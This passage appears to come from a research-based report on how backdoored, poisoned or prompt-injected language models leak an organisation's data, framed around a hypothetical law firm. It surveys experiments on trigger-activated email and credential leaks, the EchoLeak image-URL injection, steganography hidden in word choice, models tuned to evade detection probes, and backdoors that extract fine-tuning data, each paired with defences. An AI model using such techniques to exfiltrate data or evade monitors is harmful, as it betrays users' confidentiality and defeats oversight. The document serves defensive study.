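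The researchers then trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer gives it. With a threshold of 64 tokens, it revealed the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all of them from 67 tokens. The prompts were new to the model, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given rather than recite training examples. The success rate fell to about 40% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. Its accuracy on that task was 91.55%, close to the 91.68% of a model without the backdoor.

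The experiment closest to the law firm's case used a simulated email tool. Once a user's ordinary conversation with the model grew long enough, the model could write a call that emailed the conversation to a fixed address.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Model wrote the email call | Call contained the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 tokens | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% | 37% |
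| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78% | 75% |

The user never typed a trigger and no attacker sent a document. The 75% comes from 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 87%.

Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email body matched the conversation. In a 700-token conversation, that is about 4% of the text, and the model may have made mistakes after that point or stopped early. They also did not assume that software would execute every call. They call the experiment a proof of concept rather than a guaranteed way to extract data, which seems right.

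The *Sleeper Cell* model probably did better partly because it only had to reproduce a fixed command, and the computer did the copying. A model that leaks through the body of an email has to write out the stolen text token by token. But if the law firm's email tool accepts attachments, the model only has to name the file.

Seven hundred tokens is around 500 words of English, and most contracts are longer, so a backdoor with that threshold would activate on much of the firm's work. Anyone who looked through the sent messages would soon notice, but a firm that tried the model on a few short questions before adopting it would see nothing wrong.

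### Poisoned training data for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of another agent completing similar tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) studies what happens when some of those traces show an agent leaking data. In a simulated retail help desk, the planted action was to send the customer's data to an outside server when a harmless-looking piece of text, the trigger, appeared in a tool's response.

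The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 clean traces mixed with poisoned ones. With 40 poisoned traces the attack never worked, with 80 it worked in 1% of tasks, and with 100 it worked in 97%. Screening that removes some of the poisoned traces could therefore make a large difference if the attacker has barely enough of them, but almost none if the attacker has many more than needed. The screening tools they tried would usually have left enough poisoned traces for the attack to work.

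An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often collect training traces by letting a capable agent browse websites or use outside tools. Researchers placed hidden instructions in that environment, some of which led the agent to leak data. A new agent trained on those traces learned to do the same. When it later encountered the same instructions, it leaked data in 100% of retail tasks and about 92% of web-browsing tasks. Without the poisoned training, the instructions caused leaks in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web-browsing tasks, so much of the web result reflects a weakness the model already had.

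When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in a simulated airline help desk and at 100% in the web tests. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, reduced the success rate of a credential-stealing backdoor to between 7% and 20%. One likely reason for the difference is that Boisvert and colleagues planted their backdoors so strongly, by poisoning half of the original retail traces and a quarter of the web traces. A malicious publisher could poison that much data, but someone who slips a few records into a shared dataset could not.

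The team also ran two programs that inspect an agent's inputs and actions as it works. In the retail tests with poisoned websites and tools, the attack success rate remained 100% with either program running. The researchers think such programs fail because they judge each step on its own. Sending a customer's address somewhere is a normal part of retail work, so a program would need the history of the task to detect that the agent had no reason to send this address to that server.

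Boisvert and colleagues point out that if a victim restricts web access, an attacker could train the model to email sensitive material through an approved connection instead. The law firm would be exposed to this even if it blocked every website, because its email tool is supposed to send contract text to people outside the firm.

### Backdoored coding agents

A coding agent usually has broader permissions than an email assistant. It reads a project's files, runs commands and installs software, often on a developer's own computer. A planted command can therefore reach passwords and files that nobody pasted into the conversation.

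Haryati and Zychlinski describe a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for less than $50. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made the coding agent Codex download and run a script that sent the project's stored credentials to an outside server. ProjectDiscovery reported that this happened every time the trigger appeared and never on clean prompts. In Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, a request to summarise the day's meetings triggers the model to send out passwords and a transcript of the session. The Lazarus edits by Zeng and colleagues also targeted command tools.

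Haryati and Zychlinski trained a model to leak a credential at the start of a conversation whenever it has a tool for running commands. Because the tool is the trigger, someone who tests the model as a plain chatbot sees normal behaviour. To check for this kind of backdoor, the law firm would have to test its model with the email tool connected, preferably to a dummy mail server.

Most of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products, and staged demonstrations tend to use conditions in which the attack works. Still, their results are consistent with those of the more systematic experiments. An attacker can easily and reliably get a model to write a particular command, but whether the command does any damage depends on the software that receives it.

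### Code that somebody runs later

A model with no tools can still cause a leak if people use the code it writes. The code may be malicious and send data out when it runs, or it may be insecure, with a flaw that lets an attacker break in later. A leak is less certain with insecure code, because the attacker has to find out where it is running and be able to reach it.

The year-triggered model in the *Sleeper Agents* study wrote insecure code of this kind. According to Matsuoka, the code it wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but it otherwise behaved much like a clean model.

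In a more recent demonstration, the trigger was the project that the code belonged to. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, trained adapters for five models that were given the task of repairing security flaws. The models ranged from IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite to a 117-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models also inserted a line that prints "Hacked". They did this for all 613 kernel prompts and for none of the 328 prompts about other code. The requested repair was correct every time.

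The reliability is impressive, but the inserted line was harmless and easy to see. A subtle vulnerability is harder to write, and Mada claims, but did not test, that a model could learn to insert one. The evidence that the models recognised unfamiliar kernel code rests on only four files, which supplied 463 of the prompts. Mada works for AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells code analysis to organisations that want to run models on their own premises.

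The law firm's IT manager might ask the model for a script that files signed contracts into client folders every night. The script would run on the file server with access to every client's documents, perhaps for years. If the model had written it to leak those documents, blocking the model's own network connection or removing its email tool would not stop the script. Someone would have to read the script before using it, or run it under an account that can move files but cannot contact outside addresses.

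Reading the code is a safeguard only if the reader looks for things that shouldn't be there. A reviewer who checks only whether the script files contracts correctly could approve it even though it also leaks data. An experienced programmer would have a good chance of spotting a line that contacts an unknown address in a short script, but the chance is much lower if there are several thousand lines of generated code or the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake.

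### Cases outside the laboratory

None of these papers and posts documents backdoored weights leaking an organisation's data outside a laboratory or a staged demonstration. Mada writes that the attack "has already happened in the wild", but his example is PoisonGPT, a Mithril Security demonstration in which an edited model stated a falsehood and did not leak any data.

Haryati and Zychlinski discuss three incidents in which data or requests got out of AI systems that were supposed to block them. Security researchers found two of these, in OpenAI's ChatGPT and in an Amazon service. In the third, an OpenAI research agent got past its network restrictions during training, with no attacker involved. None of the three involved a backdoor planted in a model's weights. The incidents are good evidence that real systems can execute a model's harmful output and let the result reach the internet, but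 not that anyone is publishing models trained to produce such output.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. In a leak of this kind, the user still gets a useful answer and the data leaves in a message sent with valid credentials, so an organisation that does not keep records of its model's tool calls would have trouble tracing the loss to the weights. Backdoored weights may still be rare for now, because training a backdoor is harder than hiding ordinary malicious code in a model package, as in the known attacks on Hugging Face users.

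## Leaks hidden in the text the model writes

Even if the law firm removes the email tool, refuses to run generated scripts and lets the model only write text, the model's drafts still reach clients and opposing parties, any of whom could be the attacker or could pass the text on. The model can put data in a web address that somebody's software contacts, where anyone who looks can see it, or hide the data in its choice of words.

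### Links and images that load by themselves

Many chat programs format a model's output before displaying it. If the output contains an image address, the program fetches the image from that address. A web address can include extra text, which the server can record. So if a lawyer uses a backdoored model, and it writes an image address on an attacker's server with a client's name and settlement figure added to the end, the lawyer's browser sends those details to the attacker as soon as the answer appears. The lawyer may see only a broken image.

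Microsoft (2025) describes this route in an account of how it protects its own products. It also describes links, which carry data in the same way but send it only if the user clicks. A web address can easily hold a thousand characters, enough for a paragraph of a contract.

Running the model locally does not close this route. PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* describes a flaw from June 2026 in the chat window of Ollama, a popular program for running local models. The window displayed web-page code from the model's output, and that code could make the window contact outside servers and send them documents the user had uploaded. Because the flaw was in the window, it made no difference which model was running or where. PromptArmor sells security monitoring, but it found this flaw itself, and the mechanism is simple and plausible. It lists 20 vulnerabilities in AI products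 from December 2023 to August 2026, eight of which involve images in the model's output.

A backdoored model could leak data through a chat window that loads outside content, and so could a tampered chat template that inserts the attacker's address. The firm can prevent both by displaying output as plain text or by stopping the window from loading anything from outside. Microsoft prefers such blocks to classifiers, which only make leaks less likely, because a block works whatever the model writes.

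### EchoLeak: a leak without a backdoor

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the best-documented example, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted assistant that can read an organisation's emails and files. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions, and put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program then loaded the image, which sent the details to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

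The attack got past Copilot's defences at every stage: a classifier that looked for malicious instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser check that blocked images from unapproved addresses. The browser check failed because the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data reached the attacker through that service.

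The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. According to Matsuoka, Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

EchoLeak used prompt injection, which means putting malicious text in a model's input. Nobody had tampered with Copilot's model, so the attack isn't evidence of how common backdoors are. It does show that widely used office software would load a web address that a model had written. The developer Willison (2025), who had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, attributes them to a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. With a backdoored model, the planted behaviour can replace the malicious text, and then screening incoming email would not help.

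### Hiding bits in word choices

A lawyer who reads a draft before sending it has a fair chance of noticing a strange web address. Steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, is harder to notice. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in the wording of their answers.

The method depends on the fact that there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence. Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number. Meier and colleagues let even numbers stand for 0 and odd numbers for 1, and trained the model to choose, at each step, a suitable token that matched the next bit of the secret. If $v_i$ is the number of the $i$-th token in the answer, the attacker recovers the $i$-th bit as

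$$b_i = v_i \bmod 2$$

Each letter takes eight bits in standard text encoding, so a four-letter secret takes 32 bits, which the first 32 tokens of the answer carry. To recover the secret, the attacker needs only the text and the rule. Earlier methods generally needed special software to control the choice of each token. Here the behaviour is in the model's weights, so it works with whatever software the victim already uses.

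Meier and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral, each as a full fine-tune and as an adapter. After the label "Key:", each prompt contained a four-letter secret that was not in the training data. The table shows the share of answers from which the researchers recovered all 32 bits of the secret.

| Model | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, full fine-tune | 87.4% | 56.1% |
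| Llama 8B, adapter | 89.9% | 26.7% |
| Ministral 8B, full fine-tune | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| Ministral 8B, adapter | 65.9% | 15.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 87% was measured on held-out prompts, but according to the detailed results, the model had seen those prompts in training and only the secrets were new. The realistic figure for the law firm could be anywhere between the two columns, because an attacker who publishes a legal assistant can guess that people will ask it to summarise contracts, but not exactly how they will ask.

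An attacker who gets several answers carrying the same secret can take a majority vote on each bit. With three answers, exact recovery rose to 97% for the fully fine-tuned Ministral model and 100% for Llama, apparently again on familiar prompts.

### How much data can get out this way

Some valuable secrets are very small. Any whole-dollar amount up to about $4.29 billion fits in 32 bits, so a single letter written by a backdoored model could in principle reveal the most that a client would pay to settle a case. The TrojanStego models could not do this as they stood, because they had learned to send four labelled characters but not to find the important figure in a contract.

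Leaking a 256-bit encryption key at 32 bits per output would take eight outputs. If the attacker recovers each piece with probability $p$, and errors in different outputs are independent, the attacker recovers the whole key with probability $p^8$.

| Conditions | Recovery of one piece | Outputs needed | All eight pieces intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 87.4% | 8 | 34% |
| New prompts | 56.1% | 8 | 1% |
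| Familiar prompts, vote over three outputs | 97% | 24 | 78% |

This calculation assumes that the model can send successive pieces of a longer secret, which Meier and colleagues did not test. A model has no memory of the letters it wrote earlier, so its input would have to indicate which piece to send next. When they tried single secrets of 40 to 64 bits, the share of correct bits fell to between 80% and 89%, probably because the models had trained only on 32-bit secrets.

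The calculation also overstates how much information each output carries. Four lowercase letters take up 32 bits, but they have only 456,976 possible combinations, so they carry less than 19 bits of information. At that rate, a 256-bit key would need 14 outputs, and the 34% would fall to about 15%.

However, an attacker may not need a perfect copy. On familiar prompts, the fully fine-tuned Llama model got 99.2% of individual bits correct, which would leave about two wrong bits in a 256-bit key. A key of that length has only 32,640 pairs of bits, so an attacker who has a file encrypted with the key could try flipping each pair in moments. I would therefore treat a key as lost if a model like this had sent all the pieces, even though the chance of exact recovery is well below one half.

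Whole documents would take much longer to leak. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits and would need 250,000 outputs, which would take about five years if the firm sent 200 model-written letters every working day. A contract of 30,000 characters would need 7,500 outputs, or fewer if the model could compress it first. At this capacity, the leak mainly threatens passwords, keys, names and figures.

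### Attempts to hide more

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, achieved a much higher capacity with an 8-billion-parameter model. For each token of the secret text, their program records the model's ranking of it among the possible next tokens. It then writes a harmless text on another subject by choosing, at each step, the token with the same rank. They used this method to hide a criticism of Julius Caesar in a recipe for roast boar.

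The harmless text reads well only if the secret text is predictable, because then most of the ranks are low. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random string of letters and digits, the recipe became gibberish. The method would therefore work for the wording of a contract but not for an encryption key. It also needs software that chooses every token. An attacker who supplies only weights does not control that software, and one who could get code into the model package would have easier ways to steal a contract.

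In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) improved on TrojanStego while keeping the behaviour in the weights. A simple classifier trained on examples had learned to read every bit hidden by TrojanStego's odd-and-even rule. They replaced that rule with one that divides the vocabulary using the model's internal representation of each token and a secret random number, which makes the text much harder to decode without the number. On prompts like those in the original work, exact recovery rose from 17% to 30% for a Llama adapter and from 24% to 43% for a Ministral one. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a different set of prompts, it rose from 9% to 19%.

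Those experiments hid one bit per token. The same researchers argue mathematically that a model could hide ten while shifting its output statistics no more than normal fine-tuning does. Their worked example is not very convincing, because it assumes that the token needed to encode the secret already has a probability of 30%. Hiding ten bits per token means dividing the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and a group picked at random will rarely contain such a likely token. The model also has limited freedom in choosing each token. *STEAD* (2026), a study of tamper-resistant steganography, puts the average for a Qwen2 model at about 3.5 bits per token. A model that hid ten would have to write many words that it would not otherwise choose.

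### How noticeable and how durable the behaviour is

The hidden behaviour made the TrojanStego models perform worse. The fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 11.3% on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a test of following precise instructions, the losses reached 19.4% for Llama and 55.3% for Ministral, probably because such instructions leave few tokens to choose from. Westphal and colleagues found that an attacker can avoid much of this loss by including ordinary instructions and answers in the training data. When these made up a quarter of the data, their adapters lost 2.7 to 7.3 points on average across four benchmarks, compared with 9 to 19 points without them. Fine-tuning without a backdoor often causes a similarly modest drop.

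People could often tell that something was wrong with the text. Meier and colleagues warned three annotators that some answers came from a compromised model. The annotators' majority verdict was correct for 79% of single Llama answers and 80% of single Ministral ones. When they saw a clean and a compromised answer side by side, they picked the compromised one 91% of the time for Llama and 86% for Ministral. They noticed odd spellings and capitalization, which appeared when the natural token had the wrong number.

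A busy lawyer with no such warning would probably do worse. Half of the 200 single answers in the test were compromised. If the annotators' mistakes were evenly split between compromised and clean answers, they wrongly flagged about one in five clean answers. A firm would soon start ignoring reviewers who raised false alarms that often.

The position of the secret also mattered. When the researchers buried it in a long passage of unrelated text, which is much closer to a real contract, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%. Meier and colleagues still call this high, and guessing would give 50%. At 71%, though, all 32 bits would be right in only about one answer in 58,000 if the errors were independent. An attacker would need roughly 40 answers with the same secret for a 90% chance of recovering it by majority vote. Training on longer inputs might well improve accuracy.

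Further training on clean data destroyed the behaviour. After about 1,500 ordinary examples, only 65% of bits were correct and the researchers could not recover any complete secret. After 7,000 examples, the models did no better than guessing. This is encouraging for a firm that plans to fine-tune the model on its own work, but these models had not been prepared to withstand later training. The credential-stealing backdoors of Zhan and colleagues lasted far better when the models had been prepared in this way.

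### Rewriting the text before it leaves

The firm could also rewrite every letter before sending it. In TrojanStego, each replaced token has a 50% chance of giving the wrong bit, so replacing five of the 32 tokens leaves about a 3% chance that the secret survives. Adding or removing a word near the beginning does more damage because it shifts every later bit out of place. A lawyer who edits drafts heavily may already be disrupting the leak unknowingly.

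Light editing, such as changing only the opening paragraph, might not remove the secret, because the model can repeat it later in the answer. Meier and colleagues did not test a rewriting program, but they tried decoding from later parts of the text. They still got 96.1% of bits right from the 65th to 96th tokens of the fully fine-tuned Llama model's output.

The most careful test of rewriting comes from research on models that hide their reasoning from a monitor. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hide one bit, a loan applicant's nationality, in a summary of the application. They tried six hiding places and had another copy of the base model rewrite the summaries, first mildly and then aggressively. Before any rewriting, the decoder identified the nationality correctly every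 time.

| What carried the hidden bit | Decoder accuracy after mild rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raised | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

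Guessing would be right about half the time, so mild rewriting fully removed only one of the six signals. The 38% may be because the rewriter tended to swap one word for the other. If so, an attacker who noticed this could still extract some information. Neither rewriter had much effect on the last two signals, because the bit was encoded in the meaning of the text, which a faithful rewrite preserves.

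Aggressive rewriting also introduced mistakes. An AI judge found damaged content in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the hiding place. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount, and in another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". A law firm could not accept errors like these in a letter about a contract, and checking every rewritten letter against the original would use up much of the time the model saves.

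TrojanStego is more fragile than most of these signals, so mild rewriting would probably stop it. An attacker who expects rewriting can choose a sturdier method. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) presents a scheme meant to keep the message readable after paraphrasing, as long as the meaning of the text changes little. Resistance to tampering reduces capacity, though. *STEAD* reports 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens for its own scheme and about 14 for an earlier one, compared with a nominal 1,000 for TrojanStego. At those rates, a 256-bit key would need between about 3,000 and 18,500 tokens, which a single long report could supply. Both schemes rely on software that controls how the text is generated, and I know of no experiment that trained a comparably robust scheme into a model's weights.

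In the experiments in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), paraphrasing almost always removed the hidden bits. But the paper points out the further limitation that the rewriter has to be a model the user trusts, which may be weaker than the model it is checking. If the stranger's model hid a bit in which precedent a letter cites, a weaker model might be unable to find another suitable precedent. And if the firm has a trusted model that can rewrite legal letters well, it could have that model write them instead.

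The separation that Zhang and Pei recommend for tools is more dependable, and it also works for plain text. If a model sees only the facts a lawyer has selected for a letter, it has little else it could leak through the wording. A lawyer's approval is no substitute, because the lawyer has no way to see a message hidden in a good letter. Network limits don't help either, because the firm sends the letter on purpose.

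### Looking inside the model

Statistics on the text alone are poor evidence that a fine-tuned model is hiding messages, because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model writes. Westphal and colleagues instead examined the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. They put known secrets into prompts and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the hidden bits from the activations. In the last layer, the probe was right 95% to 100% of the time for most compromised models and about 60% of the time for clean ones. A second probe, which didn't require knowing the hiding rule, also distinguished most compromised models from clean ones, but less clearly.

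An organisation with access to the weights could run this test, which is an advantage of a local model. But the tester needs a clean base model for comparison and has to guess what sort of secret the model looks for. The method is also open to countermeasures. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) produced five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters that defeated such probes and still leaked four-character secrets intact 58% to 79% of the time. They then made all five detectable again by changing the test prompts.

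## Leaks of the private data used to fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning a stranger's model on a firm's own contracts might weaken a backdoor, but it also creates another way for data to leak. If the base model is compromised, fine-tuning can store the contracts in the new weights in a form that an attacker knows how to retrieve. This can happen even if the training machine is never connected to a network, because the data leaks later, when the firm publishes the fine-tuned model or lets outsiders query it, for instance through an assistant on its client website.

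Some leaks happen even when nobody has tampered with the model, because models memorise parts of their training data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal conversations that contained invented personal details. An attacker who knew only a person's name and had 50 guesses found the right email address 14.9% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the same model before fine-tuning. For dates of birth the rate was only 0.4%. The attacker also needed to see the probability of each token, which a chat page doesn't have to show. So the risk without tampering is fairly small, at least for a model of this size, but a compromised base model can make it much larger.

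### Weights that trap single training examples

The idea goes back to Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, who altered a model's weights so that fine-tuning would write individual training examples into them. Take a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ that outputs $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$ for an input $x$. If the input activates the neuron, one step of plain gradient training changes its parameters by

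$$\Delta w = -\eta g\, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta g$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ measures how much the model's error depends on the neuron's output. Dividing the first change by the second gives $x$. An attacker who kept the original weights can subtract them from the finished ones and read off the input.

Normally thousands of examples change the same neuron, and their effects mix together. Feng and Tramèr chose the weights so that few inputs would activate each trap, and so that the first example it captured would switch it off for the rest of training. The trap switches off only if the model misclassifies that example. With $C$ categories, this should happen with probability $1 - 1/C$, or 98% for a task with 50 categories.

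They tested the method on an image classifier and on BERT, a small model used here to classify questions by type. Across several tasks they recovered dozens of training examples, including some nearly perfect sentences. But the traps took up part of each model's normal capacity, which lowered its accuracy. They also reported only runs in which fine-tuning had not broken down, reasonably assuming that a victim would notice a failed run and try again.

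This attacker needs a copy of the finished weights. Recovering an example through queries alone worked only on a much simpler network, and the attacker had to feed it arbitrary numbers, which a text interface doesn't allow. The law firm would therefore be exposed mainly if it published its fine-tuned model or someone stole the weights.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the traps to adapters and text-generating models, and reconstructed 59% to 79% of the training samples. The attacker runs the central server in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. If a group of law firms trained a model this way to avoid sharing their contracts with each other, whoever ran the server could supply the rigged adapter and read the combined updates.

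A weaker attack reveals only whether a particular document was in the training data. Feng and Tramèr could determine this with certainty by querying the model, if they had chosen the document before releasing the base model. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title, describes a related attack that also works on models that generate text. Even a yes-or-no answer could hurt the law firm, since it might confirm that a company is a client.

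### A base model that repeats later training queries

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is more relevant to a firm that offers an assistant without publishing its weights. A fine-tuning example usually has a query, such as a contract with a request to summarise it, and a response for the model to learn. Before releasing the base model, the attacker trains it to answer a secret instruction by repeating queries from its training data. After the victim fine-tunes the model on private examples, the same instruction makes the model repeat the victim's queries instead of the attacker's.

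The backdoor adapts because the model has learned to produce text that resembles its training queries, rather than to recite a fixed text, and the victim's fine-tuning changes those queries. One comparison used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the model's answers to the instruction differed from the distribution of queries it had learned. Backdoor training reduced the divergence from 0.61 to 0.11.

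Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, each on 5,000 general or finance-related examples, almost none of which had appeared in the backdoor training. Without knowing anything about the private dataset, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of its queries word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word and how often queries began with it, the figure reached 94.9% for the largest model. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on a test of general knowledge.

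Both figures required many attempts. The attacker tried common opening words and requested 2,000 outputs for each, so a search with 50 words could take 100,000 outputs. At that rate, the 94.9% figure took about a million. Many outputs were partly or wholly wrong, and an attacker cannot tell for certain which queries are real and which are plausible inventions, although real ones tended to recur.

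Extraction improved as the victim made more passes over the private data, and levelled off after seven or eight. Fine-tuning an adapter instead of the full model, or storing the result at 8-bit precision, had little effect. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning mostly disabled the credential-stealing backdoors of Zhan and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks rarely conflicts with an instruction to repeat queries, and it also supplies the text the attacker wants.

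### Model code that memorises credentials

Passwords, account numbers and access keys are harder to extract this way because they are rare and look random. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack hidden in the code that comes with a model. Many popular models need such code to run, and the victim's computer executes it throughout fine-tuning.

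The code searches the training data for text formatted like a credential or contact detail. It then adds its own training signal so that the model memorises each item and returns it in response to a particular query. Each answer includes a check value that lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones. The code sends nothing out during training, and the attacker needs only the text of the finished model's answers.

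Li and colleagues planted synthetic secrets in the training data for three tasks, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on that data. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, similar to the share of private data they had found in a collection of real business emails.

| Task | Planted secrets (approx.) | Recovered exactly | Loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 170 | 98.38% | 1.0% |
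| Answering medical questions | 400 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Writing email subject lines | 850 | 99.08% | 2.9% |

Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of these secrets. On three other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the code-based attack recovered at least 98.78%. Monitoring and code audits did not detect the attack. AI reviewers flagged some of the code as unusual but did not identify it as a way to steal data.

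The attack had limited capacity. On the medical task, when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, recovery fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% for an 8-billion-parameter one. At 0.82%, the rates were 17% and 47%. Secrets might make up a larger share of contracts full of addresses and account details, but an attacker could then target only the most valuable kind.

### What each attacker needs

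| Study | What the attacker controls | Access to the finished model | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | The base model's weights | A copy of the new weights | Whole examples, but only those that fall into a trap |
| Zhang and colleagues | The base model's training before release | Many text queries | The query half of ordinary training examples |
| Li and colleagues | Code that runs during fine-tuning | A few text queries per secret at most | Short strings in a recognisable format |

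The second attack could expose the wording of the law firm's contracts, and the third could expose the bank details in them. One dishonest publisher could attempt both. All three sets of results come from experiments on public datasets, not from attacks on real organisations.

### Removing secrets before training

A model cannot memorise what its training data does not contain, so the firm could delete names, account numbers and contact details before fine-tuning. This works best against the code-based attack, because a cleaning program can also easily find text with a regular format. Li and colleagues recommend such cleaning as a basic precaution.

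Automatic cleaning is far from complete, though. When Furukawa and Oprea tried Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, it left nearly half of location mentions in place. It sometimes missed street addresses or labelled them as people's names, and it mistook unrelated numbers for dates of birth.

Cleaning also made the fine-tuned model less useful, because a model trained on placeholders such as "PERSON" tends to write them in its responses. Lawyers can easily correct these, but doing so wastes their time. When a task required personal details that the user had supplied, the model trained on cleaned legal data avoided stray placeholders in 84.8% of responses, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original data.

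Removing names and other identifiers from a contract leaves most of its confidential content in place. An unusual price formula or a planned merger can still reveal who the parties are, and these details have no simple format that a cleaning tool could search for. Someone who knows the deals would have to decide which contracts to leave out of the fine-tuning data.

Another partial defence is to change the training settings so that the model learns to predict only responses. Several training frameworks, including a popular Hugging Face library in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, train a model to predict both queries and responses by default. When the researchers trained only on responses, the average share of text that matched a real query fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, which was lower than for a model with no backdoor. They tested this on one model and one dataset, but the change is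 easy to make and works for a clear reason, since the model is no longer trained to reproduce queries.

The setting protects only the query half of each example. If the firm trains the model to summarise contracts, the contract is in the query and the summary is in the response, so the summary remains exposed to ordinary memorisation. If the firm trains it to draft contracts, the confidential text is in the response, so the setting does not protect it. Furukawa and Oprea placed personal details in the responses for this reason.

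### Refusing custom model code

The attack of Li and colleagues cannot start if the firm refuses to run code that comes with a model, though this does not protect against a backdoor in the weights. The firm can instead choose a model that a widely used software library already supports. This may rule out some newer models, but it is much more dependable than asking a reviewer to find hidden behaviour in thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

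### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one example. For any set $S$ of possible results, the method guarantees that

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

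where $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. A low $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. At $\varepsilon = 8$, ignoring $\delta$, the guarantee would still allow a result to be almost 3,000 times as likely with the example as without it.

In practice the noise blocked extraction even at high values of $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. Without noise, an average of 50.9% of the extracted text matched real queries. With noise, the figure was 0.9% at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 1.3% at $\varepsilon = 100$. But the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to 1.2% at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 4.6% at $\varepsilon = 100$, and training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Li and colleagues also reduced recovery to zero at $\varepsilon = 4$, but on tasks where the model needed fine-tuning to learn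 a skill, they lost over half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

A high $\varepsilon$ may still allow smaller leaks. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that at $\varepsilon = 10$, attempts to tell whether a record was in the training data of a small Llama adapter did little better than guessing. But Feng and Tramèr backdoored image classifiers for the same kind of test and found that the leak came close to the maximum the guarantee permits. They conclude that values of $\varepsilon$ above about 8 are unsafe when the base model comes from someone the user doesn't trust. The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers the worst case, and a malicious publisher can create that case.

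Differential privacy's guarantee applies to single examples, so a fact that appears in 20 of the firm's contracts gets much weaker protection than a fact that appears in one. Li and colleagues also point out that if the firm runs the publisher's code, that code could disable the noise, so the firm would still need to refuse custom code.

### Limiting who can query the model

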